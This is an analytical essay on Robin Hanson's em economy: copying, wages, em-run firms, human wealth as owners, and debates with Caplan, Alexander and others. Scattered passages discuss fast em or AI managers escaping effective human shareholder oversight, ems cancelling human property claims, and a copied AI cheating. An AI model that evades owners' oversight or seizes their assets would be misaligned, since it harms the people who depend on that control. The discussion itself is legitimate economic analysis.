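# Robin Hanson's em economy and whether emulation-run firms would displace human-run firms

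## What Hanson means by an em economy

A brain emulation, or em, is software that copies the signal processing of one particular human brain and so behaves as that person would. Nobody has built one. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) worked out what would follow if ems became cheap to make and copy. He concluded that they would take nearly all jobs, including management, but that humans could live well on the capital they own.

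Hanson teaches at George Mason University in Virginia. According to MIT IDE's *Q&A With Robin Hanson* (2016), he has master's degrees in physics and philosophy and a doctorate in social science, and spent nine years as a research programmer at Lockheed and NASA. Hanson (1994) had already reached the book's main economic results in *If Uploads Come First*, an essay for the magazine *Extropy* in which he called the emulations "uploads": copying lowers wages, total wealth rises, and people who have spread their savings widely gain. Twenty-two years later, the book kept those results and described the rest of a society built around them, including its cooling pipes and swear words. A revised paperback in 2018 added four sections and 18% more text.

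### How an em works

Ems need three technologies, which Hanson listed in Scientific American's *When Simulations Replace Reality*: cheap computers, brain scans with enough spatial and chemical detail, and models of how each kind of brain cell processes signals. The scan records the brain's cells, their internal states and their connections, and Hanson expects the first scans to destroy the brain they record. The cell models describe how each type of cell changes, and what signals it sends, in response to the signals it receives. Combining the scan with the cell models gives a model of the whole brain that a computer can run. The model also needs a robot or virtual body, because an em with no link to the world would probably go mad.

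The model has to respond to a given input with the same sort of output as the original brain, but it doesn't have to reproduce every molecule. Hanson compared this to "porting" a program to a new machine, which a programmer can do without understanding the program, as long as they know the language it is written in. Making an em therefore doesn't require a theory of intelligence, so in his scenario ems can arrive before anyone knows how to write a mind from scratch.

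Hanson tries to set aside the question of whether ems feel anything. The economist Bryan Caplan, writing at Econlib (2016), objects that Hanson's whole book rests on the unstated view that ems are as human as anyone, and he cites as evidence how little it says about biological humans. Caplan has a point about Hanson's sympathies, but whether ems are conscious matters less for the fate of firms, since an employer pays for work and an em does that work either way.

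The rest of the argument depends on three properties of ems, of which the most economically important is that they can be copied. A copy of an em that has spent years learning contract law can start work at once with the same training, though the two will diverge as their experiences differ. Adding a second em lawyer takes only as long as manufacturing another computer, whereas a human lawyer takes decades to raise and train. Hanson infers from this that wages would be near subsistence, with pay close to the cost of the hardware, energy and cooling that keep an em running. He also infers that there would be clans of copies descended from one human, and spurs, which are short-lived copies that do a single task and then end or retire.

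Ems can also run at different speeds. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and experiences about two years and nine months in a calendar day. Hanson expects the cost of running an em to rise roughly in proportion to its speed, from a million times slower than a human to at least a million times faster. An hour of em thought therefore costs about the same whether it takes an hour or a few seconds of real time, and a firm can choose the speed that suits the job. A fast em that wants a physical body needs a small one to keep up with its mind. A kilo-em's body would be about a millimetre tall.

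The remaining property is a limit on how far ems can be changed: Hanson assumes that brains stay so poorly understood that engineers can make only a few useful tweaks to an em's mind. His method depends heavily on this, because what economists and psychologists know about humans applies to ems only while ems stay human. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, in Slate Star Codex's *Book Review*, doubts that they would. An employer could apply the equivalent of a stimulant to exactly the right brain region, or control a worker's reward centre, and saved copies would limit the harm from a failed experiment. Hanson replied on his blog, in Overcoming Bias' *Alexander on Age of Em*, that the parts of the mind arose because they helped our ancestors compete, so it makes more sense to repurpose them than to strip them out. Even a wandering mind, for example, finds problems that a focused one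 misses. His reply seems right for the first ems, but it is less convincing for a world that can run a thousand years of such experiments in a single year.

### Method, odds and the world that results

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then asks, field by field, what standard economics, physics and social science imply. When a number is uncertain, he picks the most likely value, or a simple one that lets the analysis continue. He usually assumes competitive markets, which put companies with more expensive workers or slower managers at a disadvantage, and light regulation, under which no government stops companies from hiring copies of ems. Hanson grants that strong global controls on copying could block the low-wage outcome, but he thinks they would need a degree of surveillance that is hard to manage.

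In the passage that Alexander quotes, Hanson expects his analysis to usefully inform at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and at least 10% without that condition. He puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at under one in a thousand, as Andy Fitch reminded him in the interview *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*. Alexander complains that the level of detail seems inconsistent with such modest odds.

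In *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, a later post on Overcoming Bias, Hanson quotes the book's unconditional figure as 5% (the two numbers may come from different editions) and raises it to 80%. But the claim he offers to bet on assumes that cheap ems will arrive, since its time period begins only when an em costs no more than the median human worker. He also gives no values for the claim's two main variables, the number of economic doublings and the share of world income that goes to em work.

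In Hanson's baseline scenario, most ems live in a few dense, hot cities, work in virtual offices, and typically run about a thousand times faster than humans. The economy doubles every month or so. Humans keep most of the rest of the Earth, at least for a while. They can't earn wages, but they live comfortably on the margins of em society and grow richer from their investments as long as property law holds.

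Hanson projects that the whole era will last a year or two of calendar time, based on the three earlier eras of foraging, farming and industry, each of which grew much faster than the last. A kilo-em would experience that as one to two thousand years, long enough for institutions to rise and decay several times. Hanson doesn't claim to know what follows. In 1994 he expected the upload era to end when human-level AI became affordable, or when people understood the brain well enough to merge minds or split them into parts. In the MIT interview he said only that people and retired ems would both "care greatly" about what came next.

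### Why ems would have to come first

Hanson's scenario depends on ems arriving before other kinds of AI reach human-level ability. He assumes that other AI will be less than halfway there when ems arrive, which leaves a substantial period when em labour is in high demand. If other software already did most jobs cheaply, firms wouldn't need ems to do them.

In the 1994 essay, Hanson based his argument for this order on the brain's complexity. The brain is among the most complicated systems known, so computers may match its raw power long before anyone can write software to match its abilities. Copying the brain's existing software would then be easier. Hanson later made a rough estimate of AI progress by asking about 15 AI experts how far their own subfields had come in the previous twenty years, according to the research group AI Impacts. Typical answers were 5 to 10% of the distance to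 human level. At that rate, the full distance would take 200 to 400 years, and the century or so that Hanson allows for ems would cover a quarter to a half of it. In AI Impacts' 2019 *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, he still put human-level AI at least a century away. He argued that innovation mostly comes in many small steps and that the AI boom of the time looked much like earlier ones.

Three years earlier, Alexander had criticized the measurement because Hanson set aside formal surveys of hundreds of AI researchers, which gave dates less than fifty years away, in favor of informal conversations. Yet Hanson accepted an estimate of a century for brain emulation from a few enthusiastic futurists, without (as far as Alexander could tell) asking a single neuroscientist. Alexander also objected to the straight-line projection, since a richer world would spend more on AI research. Hanson replied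 that extra funding produces much less than proportionate progress, citing a study of crop productivity.

Alexander's more basic objection was to copying biology at all. He thought people usually find their own way to do something long before they understand how an animal does it, and he saw no reason for thought to be an exception. Engineers built cars without imitating muscle, and the first aeroplane didn't flap its wings. He added that emulation researchers in 2016 were still struggling to make a simulated worm wriggle.

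Peter McCluskey took a middle position in Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016). He noticed that Hanson had cited a second study, of total research spending in 30 countries, which Alexander had missed. He thought the median subfield was a fair guide if AI has to master every kind of task, but a poor one if success in one subfield can make the others obsolete. He also expected clever ems to more than double the speed of AI research, which would shorten the em era. He gave Hanson about a 15% chance of being basically right on the timing. Hanson replied to the speed-up argument in Overcoming Bias' *Researcher Returns Diminish*. He doubts that studying the brain's tangled circuits would even double the pace of AI research, and says that if it did, the economy would still double at least five times during the em era.

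In his reply to Alexander's review, Hanson called the scenario's likelihood an auxiliary topic and claimed less expertise on it than on the scenario's consequences. The book can reasonably focus on the consequences, but the assumption still rests on about fifteen conversations and an argument from complexity.

### Where things stand in late 2026

AI systems now write software, do research and carry out long tasks with little supervision, and their makers built them without copying a brain. It is hard to call that less than halfway to human level. Human brain emulation does not exist, so Alexander has so far had the stronger argument about whether AI or emulation would come first.

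Brain emulation has also advanced, but from a much earlier stage. In *State of Brain Emulation 2025*, the first survey of the field on this scale in almost twenty years, Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues (2025) estimate that fewer than 500 people in the world work directly on it. Progress is limited more by a lack of experimental data than by computers or algorithms. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, nobody has recorded the whole brain of any organism at the resolution of single neurons. They think faithful emulation of animals with under a million neurons, such as fruit flies and bees, could be possible within the decade for a few hundred million dollars.

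In September 2026 researchers released a wiring map, or connectome, of the male fruit fly's central nervous system. It covers over 166,000 neurons, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google maps entire brain and central nervous system*, and hobbyists soon had it playing video games. In *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, the neuroscientist Patrick Mineault (2026) concluded that "we have not uploaded flies". He found that most of these demonstrations don't run the full loop from sensing to movement, and that the Beat Saber one had been overtrained on one music track and made little use of what the fly "saw".

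A wiring map leaves out much of what an em needs, including how strongly and how fast each connection acts. Realistic behaviour can easily hide that gap, as Tuthill and colleagues (2026) showed in *The digital sphinx*. They connected the wiring map of a nematode worm to a simulated fly's body, then trained an artificial neural network to translate the worm's motor signals into leg movements. The simulated fly walked very much like a real one, but they learned nothing from it about flies or worms. This is a problem for a definition of ems based on behaviour. If the training supplies the behaviour, the product is ordinary AI with a brain scan attached, and there is no reason to expect it to share the original person's skills or loyalties.

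The human brain has around 86 billion neurons, about 500,000 times as many as the fly map. Mapping them all down to the synapse is far beyond what is technically and economically possible today, according to the University of Warwick's *How close are we to a digital twin human brain*. Costs are falling, and *State of Brain Emulation 2025* projects a price of about a dollar per neuron by 2030. At that price, one human wiring map would still cost about $86 billion. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* estimates that emulating a human brain is a few decades away.

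Hanson's fallback argument, in *Why Age of Em Will Happen*, is that brain software loses to other software today largely because it is stuck on biological hardware that hardly improves. Ems would run on the same chips as other software. They might then hold many jobs for a long time, because mental work is so varied and brains are so well integrated. He thinks his picture stays useful even if ems collect only 10% of world income. The argument is much weaker if a few key insights yield a system that does nearly all mental work better, a possibility he called "pretty crazy". Progress since then has fallen somewhere between these two cases. It came in steps and from several companies, but one broad family of methods now covers a very wide range of mental work. Hanson presented the scenario again in *The Age of EM*, a 2026 talk in Puerto Rico.

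Hanson's forecast that ems will arrive before other AI looks poor, but his economics should be judged separately. Software in general can be copied and run at different speeds. In his 1994 essay, Hanson wrote that savers should prepare in the same way if AI came before uploads. The parts of his argument that depend on ems thinking like people, keeping promises like people and feeling some gratitude toward people are harder to apply to other AI.

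### Managing, owning and enforcing

Ems could "displace" people in several senses, and Hanson's conclusion is coherent only if those senses are kept separate. A retired teacher might own shares in a company whose workers and managers are all ems. That company is an em-run firm because ems staff and manage it, and it would still be one if biological humans held all its shares. A human-run firm is one managed by biological humans, whoever owns it. Cost, speed and skill determine who works in firms and manages them, and the teacher may be completely unable to compete with ems for those jobs.

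A person who loses her job keeps her shares in the company, and if the company grows she gets richer. This can happen even while the human share of wealth, the fraction of all assets that biological humans own, shrinks toward zero.

A human's shares have value only if someone will enforce her ownership of them. If the managers stopped paying dividends, or a city of ems voted to cancel the claims of people who do no work, she would have to appeal to courts and police, and in Hanson's world ems would staff those too.

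## How em workers and managers would outcompete people

People lose their jobs in Hanson's scenario because copying workers lowers wages. In his Slate Star Codex review, Scott Alexander gave the example of Google needing a thousand Ruby programmers. Today it has to hire a thousand people, and it pays them well because good ones are scarce. With ems, it finds one excellent programmer who likes hard work and copies her a thousand times.

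As long as an em programmer earns more than it costs to run her, someone can profit by renting more hardware and starting another copy. Each extra copy pushes pay down a little, and the copying stops only when pay is close to the cost of the hardware. Human programmers compete in the same market, so their pay falls too. In a talk about the book, Hanson said wages would end up well below what a human needs to live on.

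A single clan could resist falling wages by refusing to work for less, as a union does, so how far wages fall depends on how many clans compete. Hanson estimates that almost all wages will be within about a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems of 1,000 different people compete for jobs and engineers have found 1,000 useful tweaks to em minds. Most pay differences between jobs also disappear, since a copy of a surgeon needs no more hardware than a copy of a clerk.

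A factor of four is a wide range. In his review of the book, Peter McCluskey asked whether wages would settle 50% or 1% above subsistence, and thought Hanson hinted at 50%. The difference matters a great deal to an em. If subsistence pay covers twelve hours of work and eight of sleep, an extra 1% buys twelve minutes of free time a day. An extra 50% buys all four remaining hours of the day, with more than half of the extra money left over. A human job-seeker can't live on either wage, so the difference matters much less to them.

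A human applicant also has to compete with copies of the best person for the job, because employers can choose whom to copy from billions of candidates. Hanson expects most wages to go to the 1,000 most productive clans, which are groups of copies of the same person. A firm can also train several copies of an em in different ways and then copy only the one that turns out best, which spreads the cost of its training over all the copies.

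Ems could outcompete people without being best at every job. Hanson said on The Jim Rutt Show that other software could do many jobs and his analysis would still apply to the jobs where ems win. People would also keep some work. Caplan's *Hanson's Predictions*, on Bet On It, quotes Hanson as saying that their main chance of earning a wage is in direct service to other humans. For example, a patient who insists on a human nurse won't accept an em at any price.

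### Inside an em-run firm

Hanson expects spurs to do most em work. An ordinary em that works twelve hours a day still uses hardware while it sleeps and relaxes, but a spur starts rested, works, and ends. Hanson estimates that using spurs cuts costs by a factor of two or three. Many spurs would last about an hour. According to figures Alexander quotes from the book, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute, so a spur can finish before it needs a break.

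Hanson's example is a plumber who makes a thousand copies of himself every morning. Each copy does a two-hour job, and only one continues to the next day. The plumber remembers twenty years of two-hour workdays, although his copies spent almost all of the purchased computer time working.

The drawback is that the firm loses whatever the other 999 copies learned. Hanson acknowledged in a reply to a reader at Econlib that workers in many jobs pick up useful knowledge over time about customers, tools and suppliers. Spurs would also annoy their colleagues, who would have to repeat conversations that the surviving copy never had. His solution is to copy whole teams, which then end or retire together.

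Unlike a human firm, an em-run firm with one outstanding design team can copy it to make a hundred as soon as it has the hardware to run them. Hanson concludes that more productive em firms could rapidly displace less productive ones. Caplan rejects most of the details in Hanson's book but agrees with him on this point.

Em managers would run faster than their staff, which would let each of them supervise more workers. Hanson expects em speeds to cluster at levels about eight times apart. The average American manager now oversees 12 people, according to MIT FutureTech's *The megamanager era* (2026). For example, a manager who ran eight times faster than her staff could oversee 96 people and give each the same attention. Her hardware would cost about eight times as much, so the firm would save little on computing, but it would gain because one person could make decisions that eight managers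 would otherwise have to negotiate. Attention may not be the only limit, though. IZA World of Labor's *Can firms oversee more workers with fewer managers?* notes that some firms have chosen not to give managers more subordinates because they see limits to how far a manager's ability can stretch.

A clan with members in thousands of firms has a reputation to protect, because if one John cheats an employer, others have reason to distrust every John. Hanson also expects clans to invest in the firms that employ them. He thinks this would build enough trust for workers to concentrate on being useful instead of gaming their evaluations.

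Hanson predicts that em firms would be larger and better managed than today's, with higher market shares and lower markups (the gap between price and cost). This combination is unusual because firms that dominate a market can normally charge more. It requires rivals and takeover bidders to remain a threat, and he does expect more support for hostile takeovers.

Clans would also cause trouble inside firms. A manager from a large clan could favour thousands of copies of himself when he hires, promotes or picks a supplier. Hanson thinks this would be a bigger problem than family nepotism is today, and that ems would need strong policies to suppress it. He also warns that shifting coalitions of clans may dominate politics within firms, which would then lose a lot to lobbying and frequent changes of direction. These problems could cancel some of the gains from copying and speed, but a human-run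 firm that hired ems would face many of them too.

### What a slow manager costs

A human manager could hire ems and keep the top job herself, but she would be very slow. Suppose she takes an hour to decide whether to cancel a project. A team of kilo-ems waiting for her answer would experience about 42 days. She can spare them the wait by pausing them and using the hardware for something else, so the main disadvantage is the delay in calendar time. If the economy doubles every month, it grows by about 0.1% during her hour. If she takes a week, it grows by about 17%, and a project paused for that week misses that growth.

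A human manager can make one slow decision without much harm, but most projects need many decisions, one after another. A hundred one-hour decisions would take her two and a half working weeks, during which the economy would grow by almost half. A kilo-em manager would make them in six minutes.

These costs depend heavily on the growth rate. Caplan expects ems to add only a few percentage points to annual growth. If the economy grew by 7% a year, a week's delay would cost about 0.1%, and a human-run firm could survive much longer. Speed also matters less in physical work, since concrete takes as long to set for a kilo-em as for a human. Hanson suggests in *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, on Overcoming Bias, that perhaps 20% of ems would do physical tasks.

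Hanson argues that people would lose nearly all jobs, that em managers would run fast, and that better em firms would quickly displace worse ones. He also says that people could watch recordings of fast em events but couldn't take part in them. It is natural to infer that firms with human managers would be displaced too, but Hanson doesn't quite say so, because his passage about displacement compares em firms with one another.

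McCluskey drew that inference in a comment on a post by Caplan. He calculated that if a human owner checks on ordinary em workers once a day, the workers experience three or four years between checks. Top em managers would do something like millennia of work in that time. He expected a company under substantial human control to be too static to compete with one whose managers had more discretion.

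Caplan compares humans in the em era to chief executives, who don't have time to follow the details of their firms but still control them. A human who set a firm's goals and replaced its managers when results were bad might well keep control in this way, but ems would be managing the firm.

### Would employers choose docile ems?

Hanson's picture of em firms assumes that ems behave like ambitious professionals. In his first critique, Caplan asked why employers wouldn't instead copy the most "robot-like" humans, people with little personal life who serve without complaint. His economic reason, given in Bet On It's *Robin's Turing Test*, was that owners of docile slaves don't have to spend resources frightening them into compliance. Such ems would identify with their owners and have no reason to form clans, so much of what Hanson says about trust and politics inside firms would be wrong.

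Hanson challenged Caplan to test the book on five random pages, and Caplan judged it 80% wrong. Hanson calculated 63% from Caplan's answers, or 31% if he excluded objections that assume ems would be like robots.

Hanson's main reply was that competition would select the most productive people, and the most productive people he knows are nothing like robots. He drew on dozens of articles on productivity for the book and never came across the claim that robot-like workers do best in modern jobs. He allowed in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan on Age of Em* that ems might be somewhat more submissive than workers today. But people's submissiveness has varied before. Men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between 1820 and 1850, and we can still understand them by analogy with ourselves.

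Hanson's reply is strongest for managers. A docile manager who waited for instructions from a human owner would wait for years of subjective time, so the job needs someone who acts without instructions. Docility is more plausible in routine work, and a firm could combine obedient workers with independent managers. Human managers would be displaced even if ems were docile. Caplan himself says robot-like ems would make Hanson "even more right" that inefficient arrangements disappear faster in an em economy.

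### Coercion

Caplan also asked why employers wouldn't use pain and the threat of death to motivate ems. Hanson had argued in the book that employers in advanced industries hardly ever use pain today, which suggests it doesn't motivate their workers well. Caplan answered that today's workers would quit. But an em may have no way to leave the computer that runs it. Caplan's example was the Soviet nuclear programme, whose top scientists feared execution, couldn't flee, and built a bomb quickly.

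Hanson replied that threats of pain seem useful only for the most routine and physical labour, and that slaves under Stalin and the Nazis weren't known for high productivity. Caplan answered at Econlib that the camps had low output because their main aim was to crush enemies. He added that slave owners have usually lacked good information about what each slave could do. An owner who threatened to execute everyone below the 90th percentile of output would have to kill 90% of his workers.

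Caplan argued that copying would give owners much better information. An employer could run a few dozen copies of an em under life-or-death incentives, see what they achieved, and hold every other copy to that standard. McCluskey objected that this works only if tasks stay fairly uniform over long stretches of em time. He compared em workers to sailors on the longest voyages of a few centuries ago, whom nobody at home could monitor. An employer can test how many invoices a copy can process in an hour, but would learn little from that about how well the copy should handle a negotiation unlike any before it.

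Hanson also replied, in Overcoming Bias' *Caplan Debate Status*, that because the first scans are destructive, the first people scanned would either expect decent treatment as ems or die against their will. In the book, he argued that low em wages remove most of the profit from owning slaves.

The argument about profit depends on how far wages settle above subsistence. An owner who pays ems only their running costs saves about 1% of the wage bill if free ems earn 1% more than those costs, and three quarters of it if free ems earn four times those costs. Owners therefore have little to gain from coercion only if wages fall much closer to subsistence than Hanson's factor of four requires.

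The historical evidence doesn't settle the matter. Hanson reviewed the literature on slavery and found no support for the idea that all ems would be slaves, but Bradley Hansen called some statements in that review "simply wrong" in *Robin Hanson on Slavery* (2016). Caplan admits that he relies on a single successful programme. It shows that frightened people can do difficult, creative work, but not that they do it better than free people.

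### Firms run by AI agents

Much of this argument also applies to AI agents, which can be copied and run fast without any brain scans. In *What fully automated firms will look like* (2025), the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel imagines Google replacing its 30,000 middle managers with copies of an AI version of its chief executive, Sundar Pichai. Those copies could set strategy for every product and review every code change. The firm could also copy whole teams that work well together. Patel is only 25% sure that this roughly describes how such firms would work. Like Hanson, he expects them to be much larger than today's, because dealing with a copy of yourself is far easier than dealing with an outside supplier.

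The biggest difference is how much of what copies learn is kept. In Hanson's scenario, nobody knows how to merge one em's memories into another, so most of what a spur learns is lost. Patel expects a central AI to absorb what its copies learn, either from written summaries or through direct changes to the numbers that encode its knowledge. An AI firm could then run spurs at low cost and keep what they learn, which would make its managers even harder for a person to match.

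Copies of an AI model share their training, but unlike members of Hanson's em clans, they don't descend from a particular human, remember a common childhood or invest in the firms that employ them. The developer's reputation would have to replace the clan's. A bank that caught one copy cheating would have reason to distrust every copy of that model.

Patel also thinks a firm made of copies would have no employees working toward goals of their own. That seems too strong, since copying a manager also copies any bad goals the manager has. He does expect the conflict between chief executives and shareholders to get worse, because AI chief executives would know everything about the firm and shareholders would know roughly nothing.

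So far, AI has taken over more of the work than of the management. At Google, for example, AI writes much of the code, but engineers still review it.

A company that works this way is still a human-run firm, and its managers already face a mild version of the delay problem. If an agent finishes a change in ten minutes and then waits a day for someone to approve it, making the agent faster saves hardly any time.

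## How people could grow rich as owners while losing their jobs

When the first em starts work, biological humans will own everything it depends on, including the land under its data centre, the shares of its employer and the patents on the brain scanner. In a passage that Caplan quotes at Econlib, Hanson reasons that humans could therefore stay wealthy as a group by holding real estate, stocks, bonds and patents. Without wages, they would live on what they own, as retirees do today.

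Hanson expects wages to make up a larger share of world income in the em era. People who live on investments could still receive some of that money, because ems spend most of their pay on hardware, energy and cooling. It passes quickly to the companies that supply these things, and people can own shares in those companies.

### A doubling every month

How much wealth people gain as owners depends on how fast the economy grows. Today's world economy doubles about every 15 years, according to Alexander's review at Slate Star Codex. Hanson uses a doubling time of one month for the em economy, which is 180 times as fast.

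Hanson expects an em economy to grow so fast mainly because factories could make the computers that run ems as fast as they make anything else, so labour would stop being scarce. He doesn't think the speed of em minds adds much, since a faster em needs proportionately more hardware.

Hanson estimates that machine shops and factories need one to three months to make machines that match their own in mass, quality, variety and value. He also cites a 3D printer that can print about half its own parts in three days. The printer could copy itself in a week if the other half took just as long, or in about five weeks if it took ten times as long.

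Hanson's other support is how much growth sped up from each past era to the next, which he also used to estimate how long the em era would last. If the next jump is about as large as those to farming and industry, the economy would double in between a week and a month. Hanson calls this "only a weak clue", and it rests on just two earlier jumps.

Caplan calls monthly doubling of the economy the book's "single craziest claim". He expects real growth to run into hundreds of bottlenecks, such as zoning rules, scarce natural resources and a shortage of good sites. If ems were bad at any crucial task, slow humans would have to do it. He would be amazed if ems even doubled the world's annual growth rate.

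Hanson replied that someone could have used the same argument to rule out the jumps to farming and industry. Obstacles probably delayed those eras, but people eventually overcame the obstacles, and his book is about what happens after the delays. He added that a city or nation would have a strong reason to clear the obstacles if doing so might let it dominate the world. Caplan answered in a second post at Econlib that monthly doubling means overcoming "an accelerating series of bottlenecks", because bigger and faster changes meet more of them. He thought a one-in-a-million chance of monthly doubling was generous even if ems arrived, and predicted that at least 95% of empirical growth economists would agree with him.

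One in a million seems much too confident, since no economist has observed an economy that could manufacture its own workers. But Hanson's factory figure is a better guide to how fast the economy could grow than to how fast it would. A machine shop that makes its own weight in machines in two months buys its steel, electricity and chips from other firms. The whole economy can double in two months only if the mines, power stations and chip plants double that fast too. If an essential input takes two years to double, it will soon limit growth elsewhere, unless ems find a way to use less of it.

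The growth rate matters most to people with small savings. Suppose someone wants to replace a $30,000 salary with investment income, and her investments grow as fast as the economy. She needs about $2,500 if the economy doubles every month, but about $430,000 if it grows by 7% a year. Wages would probably fall more slowly at 7% growth, because ems would multiply more slowly, but she would need far more savings by the time she lost her job.

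### Total wealth and the human share

Hanson predicts that the human share of wealth will fall while total human wealth rises fast. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose humans start with 90% of all wealth, the economy doubles every month, and human wealth doubles every 1.1 months. After *t* months, the human share is 90% × 2^(−*t*/11), so it halves every 11 months.

| Months | Whole economy (start = 1) | Human wealth (start = 1) | Human share |
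|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 90% |
| 6 | 64 | 44 | 62% |
| 12 | 4,096 | 1,923 | 42% |
| 24 | 16.8 million | 3.7 million | 20% |

After a year, people own 42% of the economy, down from 90%, but are more than 1,900 times richer. Their share would fall this much even if everyone earned the same returns, provided people spent about a quarter of theirs while all other owners reinvested everything.

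Ems might well reinvest more than people do. Hanson expects clans to become a basic unit of finance, and a clan could pool its members' savings for subjective centuries. How much ems can save depends on how far their pay is above subsistence. If their wages barely cover their hardware, they can't buy many shares, and humans' share of ownership would fall slowly.

People might also earn lower returns. Hanson expects private firms to get more support in the em era, and ordinary savers can't easily invest in them. *Capital in the 22nd Century* (Trammell and Patel, 2025) reports that private firms' share of American corporate capital has already risen from 8% in 2000 to 19%. A new firm often grows fastest while it is private, partly by taking customers from older companies whose shares the public owns. Human investors would also be slow. Someone who reviews her investments every three months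 would find that the economy had grown eightfold since she last looked, and that much of the equipment her companies owned was obsolete. She could hire ems to invest for her, but she would have to trust them.

Philip Trammell, an economist, and Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster, wrote about AI rather than ems, and mostly about inequality among humans. They argue that capital's need for labour has so far limited how concentrated wealth can become. A worker with two hands gets little use from a third hammer, so when the rich accumulate more capital, its returns fall and wages rise. Once robots can do all the work, they stay useful however many there are. The share of income that goes to owners of capital, historically 20 to 40% in developed countries, then rises toward 100%. Those who start richest and reinvest most pull further ahead, and a family that spends its fortune has no wages to rebuild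 it with.

In their analysis, humans own all the machines. A reader of the essay objected that AIs would probably end up owning the capital, because rapid change creates new kinds of assets that index funds miss and AIs would know more about them than people do. The objection applies even more directly to Hanson's world, where many ems earn wages, save and invest for themselves.

The falling share would matter most for things in fixed supply. If land prices rose as fast as the economy, they would be 4,096 times higher after a year, and a person whose money had grown 1,923-fold could buy less than half as much land as before. Food could become expensive for the same reason if ems wanted farmland, but Hanson expects them to crowd into a few dense cities, at least for a while. Trammell and Patel note that natural resources now earn only about 5% of world income, and think that percentage may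 stay low for a long time.

### People who own little

Humans can be rich as a group while many of them have nothing. According to Trammell and Patel, about 25% of Americans have no wealth or owe more than they own, and 42% held no stocks in 2022. The richest 1% of American households own 54% of the public stock that households hold, and the poorest half own 1%.

That poorer half holds about half of its wealth in real estate, usually a home. Trammell and Patel think a cheap house is almost uniquely unsuited to an automated economy, since it does nothing to produce computers, robots or energy. Much of the price of a city home comes from being near other people, which matters less when nobody commutes to a job. The median American house costs $411,000, enough to buy more than 400 acres of Montana pasture, which could hold solar panels.

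Hanson advises people to "diversify your assets away from wages". In his interview with MIT IDE, he warned that the change could take as little as five years once it began, so people should arrange assets or insurance beforehand instead of waiting for clear signs. He also suggested teaching children to be ready to emigrate to the em civilization. Saving early is sensible, but people who spend their whole wage on rent and food can't do it.

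In his 2015 blog post *Em Redistribution*, Hanson points out that most of the poor would be ems, and that a typical em would be financially poorer than the poorest human. A government that taxed the rich to help the poor, treating humans and ems alike, would therefore move money from humans to ems. Officials might account for ems being much cheaper to keep alive, but they might then encourage or even require humans who need aid to become ems, because that would lower costs. A commenter at Overcoming Bias added that people without investments in the em economy would quickly become poor, and that a human who lost em stock could never buy it back against competition from em tycoons.

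Bond and Kremens (2023), in *Income and inequality under asymptotically full automation*, model an economy in which all income may end up going to the owners of capital, and favour a popular remedy, a basic income paid for by taxes. In an em city, however, a basic income for every resident would go almost entirely to ems. Limiting it by law to biological humans would make it very cheap, since there would be so few of them, but ems would have to accept being taxed to support people richer than themselves.

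Trammell and Patel recommend a steep tax on large holdings of capital, and admit that owners would try to move their money abroad. Fast growth makes this easier. Consider an investor who has equal holdings in two countries and puts all new investment in the one with lower taxes. If she earns 5% a year, she needs about a decade to have twice as much there as in the other. If capital doubled every month, she would need less than three weeks.

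Hanson proposes a kind of insurance that workers would buy in advance. In a post at Overcoming Bias, he defines an event that triggers a payout if it happens before some deadline, such as labour force participation falling from above 35% to below 10% within ten years. A seller then splits each share in a global index fund into two claims. One becomes the full share if the event happens by the deadline, and the other becomes the full share if it doesn't. Workers buy the first kind and investors buy the second.

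Suppose a fund share costs $100 and the claims sell for $5 and $95. A worker who pays $5 gets a whole fund share if machines take most jobs, and nothing otherwise. An investor who pays $95 gets the whole share if machines don't, a slightly better return than buying the fund directly. The seller takes no risk, because the two claims together are always worth one share. The price of the workers' claim would also give a rough estimate of how likely machines are to take most jobs.

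Hanson calculates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% annual risk would cost about $300 a year. At fair odds, that buys a payout of $30,000, or one year's wages, which would be plenty if it then doubled every month. If the payout grew by 7% a year, the worker would need the $430,000 mentioned earlier, and the premium would be about $4,300. The insurance is therefore much more affordable if Hanson is right about growth than if Caplan is.

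It would still leave out many people. A worker who loses her job while most others keep theirs gets no payout, although she could sell her claims if their price had risen. Nobody gets a payout if jobs disappear gradually over twenty years. Children and people with no money to spare can't buy claims. Hanson suggests that technology firms could buy claims for their employees, and cities for their residents, but this helps people in rich places most. Trammell and Patel expect poor countries to stop catching up with rich ones after full automation, because those countries have grown mainly by combining cheap labour with imported equipment.

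The payout could also come at a bad time. In *Safety Net When AIs Take Our Jobs* (Bayesian Investor, 2025), Peter McCluskey predicts a financial crisis soon after AIs and robots replace the typical job. Workers would then receive their fund shares during a crash, and those who had to sell at once to pay the rent would miss the recovery. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected that insured people would still suffer if mass unemployment damaged society. Hanson answered that the damage would be smaller if more people had insurance.

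The trigger for Hanson's insurance scheme is still far from being met. Prime-age employment in 2026 was higher than at any time except 2000, according to a discussion on the Dwarkesh Podcast. Hanson thinks a time like this is ideal for starting the scheme, because many workers are worried about AI while most investors still consider the risk remote and would sell the insurance cheaply.

### Whether owners would stay in charge

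Caplan thinks that people who owned the em economy would also control it. If foragers and subsistence farmers owned 90% of the industrial world's financial assets, he argues, nobody would call them marginal, even if none of them ever ran a company. Likewise, he says, nobody pities General Motors' majority shareholders for not assembling the cars.

Hanson agrees that humans could own most of the em world for a while and direct how it spends its spare resources. But when an Econlib reader suggested that humans would control ems from the beginning, Hanson told the reader to consider how much control stockholders have over public firms today. A typical shareholder owns a tiny fraction of a company, knows much less about it than its managers do, and votes once a year. An em manager running at a thousand times human speed would experience a thousand years between those votes.

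Humans might lose their majority even sooner. At the growth rates in the table, their share of the economy drops below half after a little over nine months. A company with the same mix of owners could switch from a human majority to an em majority between one annual meeting and the next.

Shareholders might not need to supervise managers themselves, because the hostile takeovers Hanson expects would threaten any firm that wasted its owners' money. That threat would protect the value of shares that humans own by pushing managers toward profit. It would not help human owners who wanted a company to do something less profitable, such as keeping a hospital open for people.

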